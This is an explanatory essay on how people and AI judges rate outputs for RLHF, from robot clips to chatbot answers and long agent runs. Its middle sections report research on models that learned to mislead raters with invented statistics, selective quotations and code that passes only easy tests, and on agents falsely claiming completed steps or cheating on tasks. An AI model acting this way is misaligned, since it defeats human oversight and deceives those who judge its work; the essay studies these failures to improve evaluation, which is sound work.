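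Another option is to show raters a reference video of the target behaviour, as Kadokawa and colleagues did. Their raters took about seven seconds per query, a little longer than the 2017 raters, but their high accuracy suggests that the extra time was worthwhile. However, this method only works if someone has already produced the desired behaviour.

A fixed procedure can make raters look at the same things in the same order. *WebGPT* (2021) trained a language model to answer questions by browsing the web. Its raters had to check each answer's sources before comparing the answers, to make the comparisons as unambiguous as possible. Someone rating walking agents could check first for falls, then posture, then speed.

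However, any shared standard can remove some of the judgement that raters were supposed to provide. Training the people who labelled the running cheetah to count only forward speed would have made their labels more "accurate" but probably made the cheetah's gait worse. Raters may also change their standard once they know what their answers are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe they are teaching a system how to behave.

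### Asking several people

If raters make random mistakes, several of them can do better than one. Suppose five people label the same recent pair, each is right 62% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

P(majority correct) = 10 × 0.62³ × 0.38² + 5 × 0.62⁴ × 0.38 + 0.62⁵ = 0.344 + 0.281 + 0.092 ≈ 0.72

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three people are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. Three raters would reach about 68%.

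If five raters who are each right 62% of the time voted independently, more than half of their votes would split 3 to 2. A 3 to 2 majority is right only 62% of the time, no better than one rater, while a 4 to 1 majority is right 81% of the time and a unanimous vote 92%. Recording the share of votes for each clip makes sense because, if a program keeps only the winner, a 3 to 2 vote counts as much as a unanimous one in training the reward model.

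If raters can give only 1,000 answers, they can compare 1,000 pairs once or 200 pairs five times. Covering more pairs is often better because the reward model already averages over similar pairs. Repeated votes are most useful for checking how far raters agree, or when the program can train on only a few pairs and each label needs to be right.

Majority voting improves labels only when raters make different mistakes. Suppose one robot arm touches the dial and the other stops just short, but the gripper blocks the camera's view of the contact. The arm that stops short moves more smoothly, so all five raters wrongly choose it. Another 50 people watching the same video would probably make the same mistake. If all raters give the same answer on every pair and are right on 62% of pairs, the majority vote is also right on 62%.

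Real raters will fall somewhere in between. Suppose the deciding detail is visible in 80% of pairs, and each rater is right on those 70% of the time. In the other 20%, what raters can see points to the wrong clip, and each is right only 30% of the time. A single rater is then right on 62% of all pairs. A majority vote of five is right on 84% of the visible pairs but only 16% of the hidden ones, or 70% overall. With hundreds of raters, accuracy approaches but never exceeds 80%, because the vote is almost always wrong on the hidden pairs. Another camera angle could help with those pairs, and so could changes to the scene, like the white lines OpenAI added for the grasping hand.

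A program can also give better raters more weight. If raters err independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability C is ln(C / (1 − C)). That is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.49 for one who is right 62% of the time, so one rater of the first kind should outweigh four of the second. A rater who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, and the program counts their vote for the other clip.

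In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate each trainer's reliability during training instead of assuming it. Their program alternates between estimating which actions are best and estimating how often each trainer is right, using each estimate to improve the other. In preliminary tests, combining this method with questions about the most uncertain actions sped up learning on most tasks. The tasks included simple games and a simulation of blood-sugar control. But the trainers were simulated, and they judged single actions as right or wrong instead of comparing clips.

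Erskine and colleagues designed their method to cope with careless and even hostile trainers. An error that most raters share is harder to handle, because a program that has only their answers will count agreement with the majority as evidence of reliability. If only one rater in five notices that the smoother arm never touches the dial, the program will score that rater as unreliable and give less weight to the only correct vote.

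### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can compare clips far more cheaply than people can. Kadokawa and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on the simulated four-legged robot. For every query, the model received three frames from each of three 3-second videos: the reference and the two candidates. The researchers instructed it to estimate the body's height and angle in every frame and test whether the differences were statistically significant. They added the test because such models tend to be overconfident and rarely answer "can't decide" on their own.

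| Source of the pairs | No label | Accuracy of the labels given | Correct labels per 100 queries | Wrong labels per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 46.9% | 61.9% | 33 | 20 |
| Different policies (DAPPER) | 23.6% | 84.7% | 65 | 12 |

The robot learned the target posture when the pairs came from different policies, but almost nothing when they came from one policy. The figures varied a lot between the five training runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 16 percentage points, but the gap between the two rows is large.

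GPT-5 was much less accurate than the study's human raters on pairs from a single policy, which are the closest match to recent-policy queries. The comparison isn't exact, because people labelled a separate set of pairs chosen to cover every level of difficulty. People also watched the videos, while GPT-5 received only one frame per second, so a stumble between two frames would not have been visible to it. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better, particularly if they receive more frames.

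Close pairs are still a problem in more recent work. *SPEAR* (2026), which uses vision-language models to train robot arms, reports that the models often don't choose between two clips that look alike, which wastes the query. It also found two errors that people are less likely to make. The models tended to favour one position, often choosing the second candidate, and they sometimes attributed something in one candidate's images to the other.

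Position bias should cause the most errors on close pairs, where there is little visible evidence to outweigh it. Asking every question twice, with the candidates in opposite orders, and keeping only the answers that agree would remove most of these errors but double the number of questions. Errors where the model confuses one candidate with the other are harder to detect, since it may make the same mistake in both orders.

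Low prices also make it practical to take a majority vote over many answers from one model. The vote can average out randomness in the answers, but they all come from the same network and the same frames. If that network can't detect whether the gripper touches the dial, five answers are no better than one.

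## Ranking language-model answers and long agent runs

Chatbots learn from the same kind of comparison as the walker. The policy is a language model, and in each query a rater compares two answers to the same request, often both from the latest version of the model.

Ranking language-model answers avoids some of the problems with ranking short clips. Both answers start from the same request and the rater can read them to the end, so it matters much less whether people judge by regret or by summed reward. Language models can also write fluently before anyone compares their answers, so raters don't have to rank the equivalent of an untrained walker thrashing on the floor.

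Language-model answers are still hard to rank late in training, because both may be competent and about equally good. Text adds another difficulty, because an answer can read well and still contain an error that the rater doesn't have time to find.

### Why labs ask about their latest model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early chatbot. Contractors talked to a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at every turn. They made 44,000 comparisons with a model that had not been trained on human preferences. For 52,000 more, the model usually wrote 16 candidate replies and a reward model picked which ones to show. The last 22,000 came from models trained on earlier labels, and Anthropic updated these models about once a week for five weeks.

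A reward model fitted to ordinary replies has few excellent ones to learn from, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy improves. To test this, Bai and colleagues split their labels in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy on the first model's scores and used the second model as a check. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's were lower. The policy had apparently learned to produce replies that the first model overrated. The check involved no human raters, and the two models could have shared some errors, so the real problem may have been larger.

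With fresh comparisons, raters label the kind of replies the model currently gives. Hu and colleagues make the same argument for asking raters about a walker's recent behaviour. Fresh comparisons also have a familiar drawback, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies less varied. Bai and colleagues therefore showed raters replies from several versions of the model at once.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected comparisons in the same way for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models. Their annotators produced more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta also kept 1.5 million older public comparisons in the training data throughout, and people judged both Meta's and Anthropic's models to be significantly better after training on fresh batches. Anthropic also mixed old and new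 labels, so neither lab relied only on queries about recent policies. Some of Anthropic's improvement may have come from better raters, since Bai and colleagues think the quality of their contractors rose during the project.

### Agreement on close answers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports one of the few direct measurements of how often people agree on recent-policy queries. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts and labelled some of the pairs themselves to check their hired labellers. Two researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning, with settings that made its wording more random. They agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model that had only learned to imitate people and the other came from a person.

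If one summary in each pair really is better, and two researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, then 65% agreement means that each is right about 77% of the time, and 80% agreement means about 89%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, those accuracies correspond to gaps of 1.2β and 2.1β. The pairs from one policy were harder to rank, but people could still rank most of them. However, the agreement rates leave out pairs on which a judge was indifferent, so the full set of pairs from one policy was probably harder to rank than the pairs counted.

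Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed the pairs with each other. People tend to converge when they talk, so the 95% isn't a measure of accuracy. But the rise does suggest that much of the disagreement came from points that one reader had missed or weighed differently, rather than from the pairs being evenly matched.

The close pairs were apparently worth labelling. The data for the final reward model included more than 8,000 pairs in which the same reinforcement-learning policy wrote both summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also found that low-confidence labels were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but leaving them out made the model worse.

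Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and contractors agreed about 63% of the time, whereas the OpenAI labellers had agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs from an imitation-trained model. Recency can't explain the difference, because the 320 comparisons in Anthropic's check came from the older part of its data. Labeller training probably explains more of it. OpenAI gave its labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions, while Anthropic mostly let contractors decide what counted as helpful. The 320 comparisons may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model predicted them less well than the rest of the test set.

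As the model in *Llama 2* improved over the 14 batches, annotators called one answer "significantly better" less and less often, and the share of pairs they rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose dramatically. Touvron and colleagues explain that choosing between two equally good answers became difficult. Ties became slightly rarer in the walker study, but its later pairs mixed old and new clips, while Meta drew its answers from steadily better models. One would expect the *Llama 2* trend from recent-policy queries.

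It isn't a clean test, because Meta was also hiring new annotators and deliberately collecting longer conversations, either of which could have made people less sure.

More recent work confirms that raters agree less when outputs are similar in quality, but it compares different systems or quality levels, so it doesn't test the effect of recency. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts judged long answers from six systems, several of them similar in quality. They agreed substantially more when the analysis included only three systems, one strong, one middling and one weak. Agreement rates therefore depend on which pairs are compared as well as on the raters.

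*ReFigBench* (2026) measured this for attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. An AI judge scored each attempt, and people compared pairs of them. When the judge's scores differed by less than two points, its ranking matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance. When they differed by more than ten points, it matched 87% of the time. Both rates exclude the 30% of the 4,270 annotations in which people expressed no clear preference. The low agreement on close pairs could be due to the judge as much as the people. However, two people who labelled the same pair agreed less often than the judge agreed with a single person, so the people contributed some of the noise.

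Both studies measure agreement. *JudgmentBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy, because it paired legal work of different quality levels, such as excellent and good. Annotators preferred the higher-quality work 66.9% of the time. Leaving out any one annotator changed this figure by less than a percentage point, so the result was not due to a few careless annotators.

Whether to keep weak preferences depends on how the labels will be used. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the contractor had chosen the weakest available strength of preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly reports testing models only on "much better" judgements, because raters too often reversed the "slightly better" ones when asked again. Excluding weak preferences is sensible for a test, where each label serves as the correct answer, but the OpenAI result is a reason to keep them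 for training.

### When raters are sure and wrong

A rater who can't tell two answers apart tends to call a tie, give a low confidence rating or guess. Researchers can see from the ties, low ratings and disagreement between raters that the labels are weak. If an answer is wrong but looks right, like the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object, raters may agree and feel confident, so researchers see no sign of a problem.

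In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of failure with people before and after the model was trained, using two tasks for which they knew the correct result.

- **Questions about a story.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The rater had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
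- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The rater had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write tests and run the program on them. The benchmark had its own set of about 34 tests per problem.

The raters were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues screened out people who did badly in a trial phase, and they paid more for correct judgements. Each rater saw a question only once and didn't know whether the answer came from the model before or after training. Each task had 250 questions.

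Automated stand-ins for human raters supplied the reward during training. For the story questions, one version of the model trained with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. Another trained with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters.

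The model's answers became barely more correct in any of the three versions, but people approved of them more often.

| | Story, specific reward | Story, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
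| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The last row separates confident error from uncertainty. Raters gave their confidence that the model was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted only ratings above 50% as approval. An unsure rater would therefore not count as approving a wrong answer, and one who tossed a coin would approve half of them. On the story questions, raters approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers and gave more of them a confidence of 100% than before training. The programming raters more often chose 75%, perhaps because they knew how hard it is to be sure that a program has no bugs.

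Reduced effort doesn't explain the change. Raters used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The change also wasn't limited to a few raters, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters on the two versions of the story task and for 90% of the programming raters.

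The raters' explanations show how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations as support. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, a wrong program from after training passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. A wrong program from before training passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but typically failed the first test a rater tried.

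The time limits made this easier. A passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,700 words, which most people need about a quarter of an hour to read, but the raters had three minutes. The evidence against a false quotation was on the screen, but they had no time to look for it. Bai and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem. Their contractors often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, although they could have checked the links by clicking on them.

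Wen and colleagues' raters judged one answer at a time. Comparing two might have protected them from accepting a wrong answer when the answers conflicted, because each argument would have given them reasons to doubt the other. But two samples from the latest model may both defend the same wrong answer. The rater would then choose the more convincing argument, so the label would reward only persuasion.

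### Whether ordinary training causes it

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the experiment's code and disputes that its training was realistic. During training on the story questions, the program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer, and the reward model received no passage at all. A policy that can't find the correct answer, and gets no extra reward for finding it, can improve only by arguing better. In the programming task, the program also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code.

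Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three versions, the story questions with the general reward. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during training. That share had hardly changed in the original version, and it had fallen somewhat in their own repetition of the original set-up while the reward rose.

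They then kept the newer model but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the earlier drop in accuracy seems to depend also on other details of the set-up.

The criticism does not undermine all of the original evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people or re-run the other two versions. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and object mainly to the size of the effect and to the claim that standard training produced it. The human results still show how badly raters do once a model has become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. A control experiment by Wen and colleagues is consistent with the criticism. When they trained the models directly on correctness, the answers improved and misled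 people far less. How often a well-built training process leads to confident errors therefore remains uncertain, and probably depends on how well the reward distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

### People judging agent runs

An agent built on a language model can click, type, search and run programs. The record of a run contains the screen contents at each step, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. In most studies, people judge whether a run succeeded rather than which of two runs was better.

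*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by four agents on websites for shopping, discussion, maps, office work and other purposes. Six web-agent researchers read the records and judged whether the agent in each run achieved the goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. They could inspect the website when the screenshots weren't enough, and they settled unclear cases by discussion.

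A second expert also labelled one agent's runs on about 100 of the tasks, and the two experts agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time. The agent had succeeded on about 42% of those tasks, so chance agreement would have been about 51% and kappa is roughly 0.78, compared with 0.45 in the best round of the walker study. Agreement can be even higher when the criteria are precise. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two specialists used safety criteria written for each case and gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 computer-use runs.

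These figures look much better than those for summaries or clips, but they come from an easier task. Whether an agent changed a delivery address has a definite answer, and many of the runs presumably failed in obvious ways.

High agreement can also hide shared mistakes. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 of the best runs that the *AgentRewardBench* annotators had labelled successful, and judged that 8 had failed. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but it opened one with a screenshot from a mobile phone. The annotator had all the necessary information but missed one word of the instructions. With only 30 runs, the true share of such errors could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, and the second expert may have been stricter or occasionally mistaken. Even so, experts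 who know the field well clearly can approve failed runs.

*OSReward* (2026) uses a more careful procedure, in which three annotators label each computer-use run independently and disagreements go to a further review. This should catch a detail that one annotator overlooks, but if all three make the same mistake, the run is not reviewed.

Comparing two runs of the same agent would often be harder than judging whether a run succeeded. When an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, its runs all have the same outcome, so the rater has to judge how it worked. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compared an automatic judge with human labels in three settings, and in all three they agreed less about the process than about the outcome. The paper attributes this to process being more subjective.

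METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of how AI agents perform on software tasks, gives an idea of how common such pairs are. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on the 2025 model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two runs of a task with mixed results have different outcomes at most half the time. So if someone compared two of the agent's runs on one of these tasks, chosen at random, no more than about one pair in six would contain a success and a failure, and the rest would be ties.

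Comparing two failed agent runs is like comparing two strides from the same gait, except that the runs may look nothing alike. One may have come much closer to the goal or deleted someone's files along the way. A rater could have good reasons to prefer one run, but would have to read both records to find out.

### How much there is to read

The raters of 2017 spent three to five seconds on a query, and the raters of story questions and programs had three to ten minutes. Current agents can complete tasks that would take a person far longer. METR measures this as a time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that it predicts a model will complete half the time. In May 2026 it added an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence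 interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

A 16-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task. Agents usually finish several times faster, partly because they take fewer steps, and checking work is often quicker than doing it. If checking a run took a tenth of those 16 hours, a rater would still spend 1.6 hours on each run and 3.2 hours on each pair. In 2017, people gave 700 labels for a walker in under an hour. The same number of labels for these runs would take about 2,240 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

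A label that took three hours to produce would still record only one choice, without showing which of perhaps hundreds of steps had decided it.

METR mostly avoids reading long runs because its tasks have success criteria that a program can check. But in follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. Human judgement would be most useful for what the automatic test misses.

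### Help from AI

AI models can read long records quickly, so researchers have tried using them to help raters. Wen and colleagues list four kinds of help: breaking a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, pointing out flaws in an answer, and having two models debate it. They note that most of this research did not test these methods on subtle, misleading errors. They name one exception, Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of AI-written critiques.

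The AI judges in *AgentRewardBench* show what kind of advice a rater might get. Lù and colleagues compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels. When a judge called a run successful, the experts agreed at most about 70% of the time. Many of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's own account of the run. In one run, the user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page, but the agent opened an item from the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge repeated the claim. In another, the agent reported applying a search filter that it had failed to apply, and the judge accepted the report.

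Unlike a clip of a walker, the record of a language-model agent includes the agent's own commentary on how well it did. If that commentary is mistaken, an AI summary based on it could pass the mistake on to the rater. A summary that described only the screens and actions would avoid this particular error.

Warnings about side effects were even less reliable. When a judge based on the small model GPT-4o mini flagged a run for possible side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. The judge's warnings about loops were right 78 to 92% of the time, depending on what information it received, but it missed 41 to 83% of the real loops. Lù and colleagues did not give these warnings to human raters, so their effect on raters' accuracy is unknown.

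These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and later results are better, at least for narrow questions. In *LPS-Bench*, DeepSeek-R1 applied the same case-specific criteria as the two specialists and matched them on 202 of the 210 runs where they agreed with each other. This figure excludes the six runs where the specialists disagreed, which are the ones where a rater would most want help.

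The same problem affects any plan to divide the work between people and an AI judge. A lab could let the judge label the clear pairs and send only the close ones to people. In *ReFigBench*, people would get the pairs whose scores differ by less than two points. They would read much less, but they would spend all their time on the pairs they judge least reliably.

When METR looks for agents that cheated on a task, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and people flag others by hand. Several reviewers then read the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. This lets reviewers concentrate on runs where something may be wrong, and a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to read the run. However, they can miss cheating in runs that were never flagged.

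Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that checks a language model's internal activity, rather than its answers, for signs of deception. The probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people while Wen and colleagues trained it. A tool that catches deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that a model has learned because people approved of them.

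Raters seem most likely to benefit from help that checks something the training reward did not. The programming raters could run tests, but they mostly wrote simple ones, and the model had been trained to pass simple tests. The wrong program that passed all of its rater's tests failed nearly three-quarters of the benchmark's tests, so a tool that wrote harder tests would probably have revealed the error within the rater's ten minutes.
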